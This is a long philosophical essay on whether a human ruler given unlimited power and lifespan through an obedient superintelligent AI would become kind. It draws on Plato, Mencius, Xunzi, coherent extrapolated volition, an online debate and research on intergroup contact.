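# Would Unlimited Power Make a Person Kind? Kindness as a Stable End Point or a Small Target

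## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Whether unlimited power would make a person kind is a question about human nature, usually posed as a thought experiment in which one living person gets unlimited power and an unlimited lifespan. In recent versions, the power comes through a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that does whatever this person wants. Writers on the subject tend to call this person the "God-emperor"; this report uses the plainer term "ruler". The ruler can feed or starve everyone alive, remake the planet, and alter their own mind. The question is what the world would be like after a million years.

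The time horizon is deliberately long because even the optimists allow that the first century or two might be terrible. They conjecture that time and a growing knowledge of other people would eventually draw almost anyone toward benevolence. Their opponents hold that good values make up only a small part of the range of possible psychologies, and that a person who already falls outside that part would be even more likely to do so once every option is open. Nobody has lived a thousand years, so no observation settles the question directly. Some of the disagreement is also about what the words mean.

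### Plato's ring and Yudkowsky's question

The oldest well-known version of the question is in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon, a character in the dialogue, reports a theory that justice is a bargain. According to this theory, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others and go unpunished, and the worst is to be wronged and unable to retaliate. People who can't get the best or avoid the worst agree not to wrong one another. If the theory is right, they are just only because they are weak. Glaucon tests this by imagining what people would do without that weakness.

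Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia who takes a gold ring from a corpse and becomes invisible when he turns its setting toward his palm. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He expects both to steal from the market, kill or free whom they please, and live "like a God among men", so that they would "both come at last to the same point".

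This is a claim about convergence, that power leads everyone to the same end whatever their starting character. The modern optimist also claims convergence, but to the opposite end. Glaucon's support for his claim is thin. He appeals to what all men believe in their hearts, and he guesses that onlookers would praise a ring-bearer who never used the ring but privately think him an idiot. The ring also gives its wearer less power than the ruler has. It hides him from blame, but he still ages, lives among people he did not choose, and cannot rewrite his own mind. The story ends when the shepherd takes the throne, so it does not cover what he would be like after three hundred years.

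Much later in the dialogue, Socrates answers that the man who abuses the ring has enslaved himself to his appetites, while the man who leaves it alone stays in command of himself and is happy. Even if Socrates is right about what is good for the wearer, his answer doesn't settle whether the wearer would ever find this out. Having a million years might help him do so.

In December 2008, during a quarrel with the economist Robin Hanson, who had accused him of trying to take over the world, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, asked what a person would do if given unlimited power. He set up the question to remove excuses. A person with unlimited power has no need to crush enemies or watch subjects for signs of revolt, so anyone who does these things is a tyrant who enjoys it. The power works with perfect precision, so its owner cannot blame side effects. The machine that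 supplies it need not be a new being with interests of its own, so the owner cannot pass the responsibility on to it. Doing nothing is also a choice, since it leaves people sick and poor, although Yudkowsky thought that people who do not trust themselves with the power are right to leave it unused. Aiming for "more" does not answer the question either, because a mind can always grow larger and a population can always gain another quadrillion people without this showing what the growth is for.

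Hanson replied that he would first ask whether he would use such a thing better than whoever was about to grab it. Yudkowsky said this was a different question, because in his version the power had already changed hands.

His challenge is to make a plan, which shows what the planner thinks is good, or wants others to believe they think is good. In the million-year version, the task is to predict how someone else would behave. A sincere plan made in the first hour of a reign is rather weak evidence of how the ruler will behave in its thousandth year.

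### What counts as kindness

Kindness here means a lasting disposition to care how others fare for their own sake, and to act on that care. People often also call someone kind, perhaps rightly, for doing favours in the hope of favours in return. Such a person values others' welfare instrumentally, as a means to something else. A ruler with unlimited power needs no favours, and so would still be moved by others' welfare only if he or she valued it terminally, for its own sake.

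"Act on it" includes finding out what would help. Someone who brings a cake to a friend whose doctor has just forbidden sugar means well but has not done the friend much of a kindness. A person can also be kind to some people and not to others. A man who steals a bicycle for his niece is kind to her but not to the bicycle's owner, and a ruler might dote on a few courtiers for ten thousand years while everyone else goes hungry.

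Several things can look like kindness, including empathy and compassion. Empathy is feeling or sharing what another person feels. A man who feels a beggar's misery so sharply that he takes another street home has plenty of empathy but does nothing for the beggar. A night nurse may feel none of a patient's dread and still sit with him until morning because it does him good. Compassion is concern for someone who suffers, with a wish to help, whether or not one shares the feeling. Kindness doesn't require anyone to be suffering. A neighbour who lends a cheerful child a telescope acts kindly, and a ruler who had abolished suffering could still be kind, even with no one left to feel compassion for.

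Politeness is a matter of manner, and a person can be polite without being kind or kind without being polite. An insurance clerk can gently refuse a claim he knows is valid, and a surly mechanic can fix a stranger's car for free. Cooperation depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. Two smugglers may keep every bargain for twenty years, though each would inform on the other as soon as he would gain by it. Nobody has anything to offer the ruler or any way to hurt them. So if Glaucon was right that ordinary decency is mostly cooperation, the decency people see around them is little evidence of how a ruler would behave.

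### Four ways the world could end up

The debate often speaks of good and bad outcomes, which is too coarse. At least four are worth keeping apart.

In a kind world, the ruler's power serves everyone's good. In an indifferent world, people still exist, but the power does not serve them, and they do well or badly depending on circumstances. For example, the ruler might approve a plan for managing humanity in the first year and never read a report on it again. In a cruel world, the power keeps people in misery. In an empty world, nobody remains whose life can go well or badly, except perhaps the ruler, because the machine has taken people apart for raw materials or replaced them with puppets that experience nothing.

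These are descriptions of worlds, and a world can be cruel or kind even if its ruler's state of mind is not. If a conqueror orders the machine to punish a defeated people for ever and then retires into private bliss, the world is cruel even though no one in it still takes pleasure in cruelty. A ruler who gave the power back out of boredom with governing might leave a fairly kind world without having been kind.

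The inhabitants' approval can't serve as the test either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 question proposed making everyone constantly happy by design and reprogramming them to endorse whatever the ruler did. But a ruler who can install approval can do so in any of the three worlds that still have people in them, so the standard has to come from outside the ruler's reach. In practice, that means the judgement of people now, before anyone has edited them. They disagree about what a good life is, which leaves the word "kind" somewhat vague.

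The claim that almost no ruler would leave a cruel world is much weaker than the claim that almost every ruler would leave a kind one, because a ruler could also leave an indifferent or an empty world. Evidence that few people enjoy cruelty for long would support the weaker claim but do very little to support the stronger one.

### Attractors and small targets

An attractor is a state that a changing system moves toward and returns to after a small disturbance. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom and rolls back there if nudged. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there. For the marble, the basin is the inside of the bowl up to the rim. A hard enough knock sends the marble over the rim, possibly into another bowl.

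A small target is a set of outcomes that takes up little of the space of possible outcomes. A blindfolded person sticking a pin into a bowl would almost never hit the very bottom, but a marble released anywhere inside the bowl ends up there. So kindness could be both a small target and an attractor, and showing that it is small does not show that people fail to reach it.

The share of possible characters that are kind does not by itself determine how many rulers end up kind. Suppose 100 rulers each start with a different one of 100 possible characters, only 2 of which are kind. If the 2 kind rulers stay as they are and 88 of the others drift over time into one of the 2 kind characters, 90 rulers end up kind. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 characters are kind, but kindness is unstable under power. If all 60 rulers who start kind drift away from kindness and no others become kind, none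 of the 100 ends up kind.

| Size of the target | Pull toward it | Kind at the start | Kind at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Strong | 2 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Small | None | 2 of 100 | 0, or 2 if the kind pair hold firm |
| Large | Strong | 60 of 100 | perhaps 95 of 100 |
| Large | None, and kindness unstable | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The same thing happens if people can drift both ways. Suppose that in each century 1 in 100 of the unkind rulers becomes kind and 1 in 1,000 of the kind ones becomes unkind. The proportions settle when equal numbers change in each direction, which happens when there are ten kind rulers for every unkind one, or about 91 per cent. If the two rates are swapped, about 9 per cent are kind. The number of kind rulers at the start, whether 2 or 60, matters a good deal in the first few thousand years but has no visible effect after a million. This assumes that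 the rates stay constant and that no change is permanent, and a ruler with unlimited power might well break both assumptions.

A person who argues from the smallness of the target also has to argue that nothing pulls toward it, or that power destroys whatever does. A person who argues that kindness is an attractor has to say how wide its basin is, because an attractor that captures only 5 characters in 100 offers little reassurance. A few other attractors with narrow basins would rule out the claim that everyone would grow kind, but not the claim that *almost* everyone would.

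The example also treats all 100 characters as equally likely, which real ones are not. A lottery among all adults would draw on a different mix of people from a struggle won by the most determined competitor. Whether the target is small depends on the space of possibilities it is measured against. Kind minds might be one in a billion of all conceivable minds and still half of all human ones. Pessimists tend to consider everything a ruler could turn into, while optimists tend to consider the ways a human being is likely to develop, so either side can be right about the space it has in mind.

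### What a ruler would become, and what a ruler would want on reflection

The question so far has been about drift, meaning what a person with this much power would actually become. People in this debate often confuse drift with what the same person would want after ideal reflection, which is usually called extrapolated volition. Ideal reflection here means that the person knows more, thinks faster and is more the person they wished to be.

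LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* uses an example to distinguish a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Box A is his decision and box B is his volition, because he wants the diamond. A friend who knows where the diamond is would not help Fred by giving him box A. To help, the friend has to work out what Fred would ask for if he knew what was in the boxes.

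Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to the goals of a future AI, with humanity as a whole in Fred's place. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* asks people to imagine that they know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, have considered all the arguments, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or more ability to change themselves. The AI then acts on whatever most people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably agree in wanting. Nearly all of them might agree that they do not want to become paperclips, but agree on much less beyond that. A single ruler needs only the extrapolation, since there is no one else to agree with. The definition does not mention kindness, and its phrase about being more the person one wished to be refers to the ruler's own wishes, whatever those are.

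A ruler may turn out crueler or kinder than their extrapolated volition. Someone whose fully informed self would be horrified by a massacre may order one in the first week, surround themselves with flatterers and never think about it again. Someone else might conclude, with perfect information and endless patience, that they prefer domination, yet soften in ordinary life because they like their grandchildren and want the grandchildren's friends to be treated well. Studies of people in power and the records of actual reigns are evidence of what rulers become. They are much weaker evidence about ideal reflection, which no ruler has undergone, so arguments about it have to rely mostly on the philosophy of what people would want if they were better informed.

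Which of the two matters depends on what it means for the machine to be "obedient." It could give Fred the box he names, or the box he would name if he knew what was inside. On the first reading, the ruler's character as it actually develops decides what happens to everyone else. On the second, the ruler's extrapolated volition decides, and a foolish order in the first week might never take effect. Two people can disagree about whether a given ruler would leave a kind world simply because they have pictured different machines.

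## The argument that an immortal ruler would grow kind

### Mencius and Xunzi

The idea that people turn toward kindness unless something stops them is about as old as Glaucon's opposite view. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, spent years travelling between China's warring states, urging their rulers to govern more gently. In *Gaozi I*, a part of his collected sayings that the Chinese Text Project publishes in English, he argues with the philosopher Gaozi, who compares human nature to water whirling in a corner. The water will run east or west, depending on where someone opens a channel, and Gaozi concludes that people lean no more toward good than toward evil. Mencius answers that water runs east as readily as west, but it doesn't run up as readily as down. It takes force to splash water over your forehead or to dam it and lead it up a hill, and Mencius thinks some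 similar force is at work when people do wrong.

The comparison with water proves little, because Gaozi and Mencius each picked a different fact about water and neither showed that human nature shares it. It does illustrate an attractor clearly, though. If people tend toward goodness as water runs downhill, and only force diverts them, then a ruler whom nobody can force should become good at least as easily as anyone else. The example of the dam somewhat weakens this argument. Splashed water falls back within a second, but dammed water stays uphill for as long as the dam stands, and a ruler with unlimited power could keep up whatever holds back their own goodness for a very long time.

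Mencius has a better argument elsewhere. In the Chinese Text Project's *Gong Sun Chou I*, he asks his listeners to imagine someone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. He says anyone would feel alarm and distress, and not because they want the parents' favour or the neighbours' praise, or fear a reputation for having been unmoved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* quotes a different translation, in which the last of these motives is dislike of the sound of the child's cries. A concern that rested on favour, praise or reputation would disappear once a ruler had no use for them, and a ruler who merely disliked the cries could arrange not to hear them. If Mencius is right to exclude all of these motives, the distress is the beginning of care for another person's sake, and gaining power is no obvious reason for that care to stop.

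Mencius treats this feeling as only a beginning, and does not claim that everyone who had it would run to the well. He calls such feelings "sprouts" and says that fully grown they would be enough to protect everyone in the world, but that undeveloped they would not even make a man look after his parents. He once spoke with a king who was ruining his subjects with wars and taxes, but who had spared an ox on its way to slaughter because it looked as frightened as an innocent man going to his execution. Mencius reminded him of the ox because he wanted the king to see that his subjects were suffering too, feel the same pity for them, and change his policies. But the king had pitied the ox after seeing it, and an immortal ruler need never see the suffering that would prompt such a feeling.

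Mencius thought that most people need enough to eat and some moral education for this kind of growth, and a good deal of personal effort to get very far. The ruler has enough to eat but may have no teacher, and nobody can make them try. Mencius also noticed that plenty has its own dangers. A beggar will refuse trampled food even if it would save his life, while a man offered an enormous official salary takes it without asking whether he should.

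"Human nature is good" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in this period, a thing's nature meant what it would develop into in a healthy environment. An orange tree's nature is to bear fruit, although most orange seeds never germinate. Human nature could be good in this sense even if hardly anyone was good. The argument also risks being circular, if it defines good people as those who grew up in a healthy environment and a healthy environment as one where people turn out good.

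Mencius used the story of Ox Mountain to explain how people can have a tendency toward goodness and still not become good. The mountain once had fine trees, but people from a large state nearby cut them down. Rain and dew brought up new shoots, which cattle and goats ate, until the slopes were so bare that visitors assumed nothing had ever grown there. Mencius thought that human goodness recovers a little every night, and that what a person does during the day can destroy the new growth. The outcome therefore depends on how fast goodness grows back and how fast it is destroyed. More time alone would not make a person good, just as more rain would not restore the mountain while animals still grazed there.

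Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, denied that people have any inborn goodness to recover. In *The Nature of Man is Evil*, he wrote that people are born envious and greedy for gain, and become good only through training, just as crooked wood must be steamed and bent to become straight. He thought a hungry man who lets his elders eat first is acting against his natural feelings. If the prince's authority, the laws, the rules of conduct and the punishments were taken away, he expected the strong to rob the weak at once, and the many to tear the few apart.

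Like the people in Xunzi's thought experiment, the ruler has no prince or law above them. But the experiment is a poor model of a reign because it removes the restraints from everybody at once. Some of the resulting violence would come from shortage and from the fear of being robbed first, and the ruler faces neither.

Mencius and Xunzi also disagreed less than their slogans suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, Xunzi used "nature" for what people have from birth, whereas Mencius used it for what they tend to become, and both believed that anyone could become good. Robins (2015), in *The Development of Xunzi's Theory of Xing*, points out that only one text in Xunzi's collected works claims that human nature is bad, and that many scholars doubt this was his basic view.

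Mencius and Xunzi disagree about where a person finds a model of good conduct. Mencius found it in a person's own feelings, like the one at the well, while Xunzi found it in the rituals that ancient sages had handed down. If Xunzi was right, the ruler needs correction that nobody is in a position to give. But the ruler might still have a small chance of becoming good, since Xunzi's sages became good without earlier sages to teach them. They marked out the right way to live as people mark the dangerous places in a river crossing. A ruler with endless time might also find the right way by trial and error, though other people would suffer most of the harm from the errors.

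### The modern conjecture

In March 2025 an optimist in the online debate about AI offered a version of the argument that deals directly with the immortal ruler. Where Mencius begins with compassion, he begins with the wish for company. Set out in order, the reasoning runs:

1. People want to go on being more or less human, and to live among others who are more or less human.
2. The ruler can have what they want, so they will stay that way, in that sort of company, for a very long time. What counts is lived experience, not years on a calendar.
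3. As long as this lasts, the core human drives keep working.
4. If those drives keep working for long enough, they eventually lead to benevolence toward people in general.
5. So the ruler ends up making a good world.

The optimist said only that the drives might lead to benevolence. He posed this as a question, with a couple of ideas toward an answer, and objected when a critic read him as assuming that bored tyrants must turn good. He conceded that the outcome would be unpredictable if the ruler altered their own mind into something no longer human. He also granted that Genghis Khan might spend his first two hundred years doing more of the killing and raping he was used to, but asked what Khan would do after that.

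He was willing to consider that only 10,000 people now alive, or one in 800,000, might as ruler leave a world that was worse than nothing after a million years, and that there might be no such people at all. The most likely exception he could think of was someone so permanently deluded and violent that they never got bored or grew, but who could still give a machine coherent orders. Even if no one would leave a world worse than nothing, a great many rulers could still leave an indifferent or empty one. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, makes a separate optimistic case about bad rulers, based on what they would want after reflection rather than how they would develop.

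The conjecture rests on the idea that the effects of good drives add up over time more than those of bad ones. Two people who have had a good conversation can start the next one from where they stopped, but a man who enjoys frightening his servants gets about the same thing from it the thousandth time as the first, or less. If this pattern holds generally, even a weak wish for other people's company could matter more after ten thousand years than a strong taste for domination. The optimist gives two reasons why the pattern might hold.

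### Communing

One is a drive he calls communing. He thinks nearly everyone wishes, deep down, to talk with someone, to look at something together, to understand and be understood, and to lift what neither could lift alone.

To be real company for the ruler, another person must be truly separate and equal. The ruler can never fully predict such a person, however long they have known each other, because the person keeps inventing things and can reflect on themselves and on the friendship. The person also needs some authority over their own future, since a courtier who agrees only for fear of being killed can't offer much companionship. A ruler who wants company, not just an audience, therefore has a selfish reason to set at least some people free. The optimist wonders whether Genghis Khan, still alive a thousand years after conquering everything, would still want to be surrounded by minds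 in which nothing was allowed to grow, but says he is unsure.

So far, the argument covers only the ruler and a few free friends. To extend it to everyone, the optimist relies on the way influence spreads. People who spend time together pick up each other's habits of thought and pass them on. If the ruler is open to a friend's influence, the friend to a cousin's, and the cousin to a village's, then the village slightly influences the ruler. The optimist expects that, given enough time, this would bind everyone to everyone else, and that by default nothing would stop it.

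History suggests that people can treat a few others as equals for a long time without extending that treatment to everyone. The citizens of ancient Athens argued with one another as equals but kept slaves, whom many of them spoke to every day. Masters and slaves surely influenced one another, yet slavery lasted for centuries. Athens did not last a million years, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it does show that a small class of equals can satisfy a wish for equals. A ruler could also keep the classes apart better than the Athenians did. If the ruler's twelve free friends all lived in a sealed palace, they would have no contact with relatives or villagers outside it.

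A critic in the same debate doubted that the friends would have to be human. The machine could supply companions, and he thought it very unlikely that only real people could satisfy human social instincts. The optimist replied that most people, given the power, would not replace those they love with improved copies. That seems right, but this reluctance would protect only the people the ruler already loves, and the ruler has never met most of humanity. If the machine could make companions who really were independent and equal, they would meet every condition for communing, and the ruler would need no one else.

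### Knowing someone and being able to love them

The optimist's other argument is that learning more about someone increases the capacity to love them faster than the capacity to hate them.

People can hate with very little information. A soldier can want to kill a man knowing only that he is on the enemy's side of the river. Compassion for a complete stranger is harder, and helping someone well takes detailed knowledge of what is good for them, such as knowing that a friend can't have sugar before baking them a cake. Learning more can make things worse for a time. A woman who looks into her business partner's accounts may come to hate him. The optimist asks whether her hatred would survive if she went on to learn about his debts, his childhood and his worries. He cites Ender, the boy commander in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, who finds that he cannot understand an enemy completely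 without loving him. But Ender adds that this is the moment at which he destroys his enemies, so the example only partly supports the optimist.

The effect of knowledge also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who assumed that all foreigners were wicked will probably think better of them after meeting a few hundred, while someone who believed that everybody was kind will be disappointed. A psychopath who learns more about people may mainly learn how to exploit them.

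The optimist raised the worst case himself. A torturer who knows a victim thoroughly can work out what that victim would find most unbearable, so here detailed knowledge makes hostility far more effective. The optimist answered that love and cooperation can keep growing without limit, and so can what a person values. A torturer who always wanted to do the worst thing possible would have to keep finding out what the victim had come to love, and keep supplying the victim with more love. The optimist admitted that he did not know what to make of this, and that the outcome would still be very bad. The argument also fails for a torturer who is satisfied with what he knew in the first year, because he would never have to give the victim anything.

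Another critic pointed out that spouses know each other better than almost anyone else does, yet many marriages end in bitter divorce. The optimist answered that he was talking about thousands of years, and that he had claimed only a growing *capacity* for love, not that people who know each other must "magically start loving each other". The critic had anticipated the point about time and was not satisfied by it. He thought couples get stuck as what used to be fun becomes repetitive and each evening falls a little short of what they expected. Knowing more makes it worse, in his view, because they learn that the annoying habits are part of who the other person is. The optimist responded that nobody would put up with this for a thousand years, and that long before then both people would have grown bored with themselves as well and learned to keep finding new ways to play.

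That may be so, but being able to love people is different from loving them, and this difference considerably weakens the argument. A ruler could be capable of loving everyone alive and never learn any of their names. The ruler would need a reason to learn about people and then to act on that knowledge. A wish for company might provide one where people at court are concerned. Studies of ageing and of contact between groups offer some evidence about how much acquaintance changes people over ordinary lifetimes, but most of the people studied could not easily avoid others.

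### The ruler with racist friends

The critic who doubted that companions had to be human gave the example of a racist ruler who surrounds himself with hand-picked racist friends. He asked whether they would eventually develop empathy for everyone just by spending time with one another. Nobody in the group ever has to deal with a person of another race or learn anything about one. The critic added that groups like this don't seem to give up their views on their own, though he offered no data. Dictators already tend to end up among people who agree with them, and only the need to keep control of the population forces them out of that circle. A machine that managed the population for them would remove that need.

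Mencius made a similar complaint. He said that even a hardy plant will not grow if it gets one day of warmth and then ten days of cold. He rarely had an audience with the king, and as soon as he left, the people who were a bad influence on the king came back. The racist ruler has arranged never to meet anyone who, like Mencius, might improve him.

The optimist asked what these friends would be doing after a thousand years, or a million. The critic thought they would probably either keep one another radical forever or change so much, by small steps, that they were no longer human in the sense the conjecture requires. He expected the optimist to reply that the friends would get bored and start looking for new kinds of people. He argued that they would ask the machine for new company that suited their prejudices, because they were there to enjoy themselves, not to have a moral crisis. If they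 still got bored, they could wipe their memories and start again.

The optimist accepted nearly all of this but drew a different conclusion. Suppose they create only racists of their own race. Their world then contains no other races, so their racism has no target. They sometimes joke about people they consider inferior, but the jokes are hollow because nobody present has ever had to deal with such people. They also need something to fill the time, and the only pursuits he could imagine lasting so long were open-ended ones such as mathematics, art, self-examination and redesigning oneself. People absorbed in these would start to care less about ancestry and more about things like who had good taste in theorems or novels. If the machine had been keeping the other races in an enclosure all this time, somebody might eventually notice that the people inside had all the qualities the court now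 found interesting. The court might then ask them to join in.

This is a good reply to the claim that the friends would stay actively hateful, since it sounds hard to spend a million years hating people one never meets. But the friends could lose their prejudice through disuse without becoming kind, and for most of the story nobody at court thinks about the people in the enclosure, who may have spent nine hundred thousand years there. If the ruler instead killed them in the first year, nobody would be left to invite, however cultivated the court later became.

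The glance back offers less comfort if the enclosure might be cleared away first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each century there is one chance in a thousand that someone at court looks into the enclosure and decides to open it. The chance of this happening is only about 1 per cent in the first thousand years, but over a million years it is practically certain, and the optimist's appeal to time relies on this kind of reasoning. Suppose there is also one chance in a hundred, each century, that someone clears the enclosure away because they want the land. Then the enclosure is cleared before anyone opens it about ten times out of eleven.

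### Which premises the two sides depend on

The critic's main objection was that a ruler would very rarely stay human and in close contact with the rest of humanity for thousands of years. A rash or callous decision early on would probably have broken those conditions, so he thought it hardly mattered whether people grow nicer to one another over time. This objection does not address the step from human drives to benevolence. The optimist complained, with some justification, that people kept telling him something bad *could* happen, which he had already accepted. He wanted a reason to think that a ruler who likes being human and having people around would, with high probability, permanently give up both.

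The objection about the racist friends is stronger, because it holds even if the ruler stays human, has human company and keeps every ordinary drive. The first premise can mean two things. It may mean that people want *some* human company, which is surely true of almost everyone, but a dozen agreeable friends are enough to satisfy that want, and it gives the ruler no reason to be kind to anyone else. Or it may mean that people want to live among others they did not select, who are free to tell them they are wrong. A ruler who wanted that might well be drawn toward benevolence, but it is much less clear that people do want it, and those who have been able to choose their company have often chosen otherwise. The optimist needs the weaker reading to make the premise plausible and the stronger one to conclude that the ruler would become benevolent. He relies on the glance into the enclosure to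 connect the two readings, and that works only if the people inside are still alive when it happens.

### Whether anything could test it

The critic who had brought up divorce objected that he did not see how anyone could have arrived at the conjecture if no observation could count against it. A third critic, who thought kindness was a small target, had trouble arguing against the conjecture for much the same reason. He could point to unkind old people and to criminals who keep reoffending, but the optimist could always say that they needed another two hundred years. He ended up asking what kinds of argument anyone should use in this debate.

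The optimist considered looking at peoples who have kept a common identity for thousands of years, to see whether pairs of them in continual contact had grown friendlier. He didn't think the comparison was very good, because a people is different from a single person and few such pairs have stayed in touch for long enough. His main answer was that people have often reasoned with some success about things that had never happened, by working through the logic, and that he had offered two arguments of that kind.

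He is right that this can be done, but it usually works best when the reasoning can rely on something already tested. Engineers could calculate the path of the first spacecraft to the Moon because they had laws of motion that had held up everywhere else. There is no comparable law of how a person's character develops over ten thousand years. Parts of the conjecture can be checked against ordinary experience. It would count against the conjecture if people regularly hated their enemies more as they learned more about them, and the hatred kept growing the longer they studied them. Reasoning alone can also show that wanting some company doesn't lead to freedom for everyone, but it can't show how often a bored ruler would look beyond the company he already has.

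## Whether people grow kinder with age and acquaintance

Parts of the optimist's argument can be tested in ordinary lives. If knowing people makes them easier to love, people who meet members of a group they dislike should dislike the group less, and people who get to know a stranger should usually like that stranger more. If time itself improves people, older people should be kinder than younger people. Even where these predictions hold, the cause matters, because a ruler who never ages and chooses all their company would lack many of the things that might make ordinary people kinder.

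### Contact between hostile groups

Much of the research on acquaintance is about prejudice. In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when the two sides meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He warned that without these conditions, "the more contact the more trouble".

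*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies from 1940 to 2000, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. In 94 per cent of the samples, people who had more contact with a group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so differences in contact accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice.

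Only 5 per cent of these studies were true experiments, and most were surveys or field studies. It is hard to tell from a survey whether contact made people tolerant or tolerant people sought contact. Pettigrew and Tropp checked this by comparing situations where people could avoid the other group with those where they couldn't. The correlation was −0.28 where participants had no choice and −0.22 where they had full choice. This difference disappeared after adjusting for the quality of the studies. But if the whole effect had come from tolerant people seeking contact, it should have been much weaker where participants had no choice.

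Their results on strangers support the optimist even more strongly. Contact correlated with less prejudice toward the whole group (−0.21) almost as strongly as toward the people met (−0.23). In a small set of 18 tests, it also correlated with less prejudice toward other groups not involved in the contact. If this is right, a ruler who made a few friends among a despised people might come to care about the rest of that people too.

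*What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) examines how well these findings hold up in experiments that assign contact at random and measure prejudice at least a day after the contact begins. Out of hundreds of studies, 27 qualified. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 analysable comparisons. The average reduction was 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). It was smaller, at 0.25, for prejudice about race, ethnicity, religion and immigration, and larger for prejudice against disabled people.

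There were also signs that the average was too high. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. When Paluck, Green and Green extrapolated to a study of infinite size, the effect was about zero, although the margin of error was very wide. In three of the experiments, the researchers had committed to an analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result. The average effect in those three was 0.016.

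This seems to contradict Pettigrew and Tropp, who found larger effects in more rigorous studies. But they judged rigour by criteria such as the reliability of the questionnaires and the quality of the control group, and a study can do well on both and still have been published only because it found an effect. In one of their own tests for missing studies, the overall effect also disappeared, although a weaker one remained in the studies with strong control groups.

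Later reviews have not settled how much contact between groups reduces prejudice. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* combined 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, along with worrying signs of publication bias. Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) used only the 41 experiments with main outcomes registered in advance and found an average effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. In-person contact that met all four of Allport's conditions worked no better than the rest.

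The last column of the table uses these averages to estimate how often a randomly picked person who had the contact would be less prejudiced than a randomly picked person who did not. If contact had no effect, this would be 50 times in 100. The calculation assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Times in 100 that the person with contact is less prejudiced |
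|---|---|---|
| Experiments in Pettigrew and Tropp | 0.71 | 69 |
| Randomised trials in Paluck, Green and Green | 0.39 | 61 |
| Papers in Clochard | about 0.3 | 58 |
| Pre-registered experiments in Lowe | about 0.1 | 53 |

The lowest of these figures seems the most trustworthy because it comes from the studies best protected against selective reporting. The optimist's claim is about centuries, not a few weeks of evening classes, so this figure doesn't refute it. If people lost a tenth of a standard deviation of prejudice every year, they would have very little left after a hundred years.

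But there is no good evidence that the gains add up in this way. The contact in the trials that Paluck, Green and Green collected ranged from a single short meeting to a year or more of living together, and none of the trials on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25. Pettigrew and Tropp found a weaker effect when the comparison group already had extensive contact with the other side (−0.14) than when it had none (−0.24). They treated this as a flaw in the comparison, since both groups had already had some contact. The effect would also be weaker if the first few meetings produced most of the gain.

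### Team-mates and strangers

The ruler's friends are a tiny part of humanity, so the optimist needs kindness to spread from people the ruler knows to people the ruler has never met. Mousa tested this kind of spread in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020). She recruited 42 amateur football teams of Iraqi Christians whom Islamic State had driven from their homes, to play in two-month leagues. Many Christians in the region believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. She gave each team three extra players. A random half of the teams got Muslims, who had also fled Islamic State, and the others got more Christians. She had data on 183 to 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

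Playing with Muslims changed how the Christians treated Muslims they knew from the league. They were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team for a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to agree to join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

To see how the players would treat strangers, Mousa gave each of them a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and invited them all to a mixed dinner with their families. She also let them donate their one-dollar survey payment either to a Christian organisation or to a charity that helped both faiths. She could not detect a difference on any of these measures between players with Muslim team-mates and those without. Players with Muslim team-mates agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic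 and religious divisions were arbitrary, but they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and no less inclined to blame Muslims for what Christians had suffered.

There are at least two possible explanations. Perhaps affection for a team-mate doesn't extend to other people who share his religion. Or perhaps it extends a little, but not enough to get someone to drive to Mosul, which takes fuel and time and is probably somewhat frightening, whereas voting for a sportsmanship prize takes almost no effort. The second explanation would be good news about the ruler, who can feed a distant city with little effort. Mousa mentions both possibilities, and her data can't separate them, though she also found no detectable difference in the dollar donation, which was cheap. Lowe's review also found that contact improves people's behaviour and attitudes more toward those they have met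 than toward the group as a whole, which casts doubt on the optimistic result from 2006.

The effect of contact also depends on whether people cooperate or compete. In *Types of Contact* (2021), Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket leagues or to a control group. Chance also decided whether league players had team-mates from other castes and which opponents they faced. Men who played alongside other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded with them more efficiently and favoured their own caste less. Playing against other castes generally had the opposite effect on contact and trade, but the good effects outweighed the bad ones in this setting.

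The ruler's position is like neither of these. Nobody can compete with the ruler, so the harm from rivalry should fade, which helps the optimist's case. But the ruler also doesn't need anyone's help to win. A batsman has to rely on his batting partner, whatever the partner's caste, whereas the ruler can have the machine do the job.

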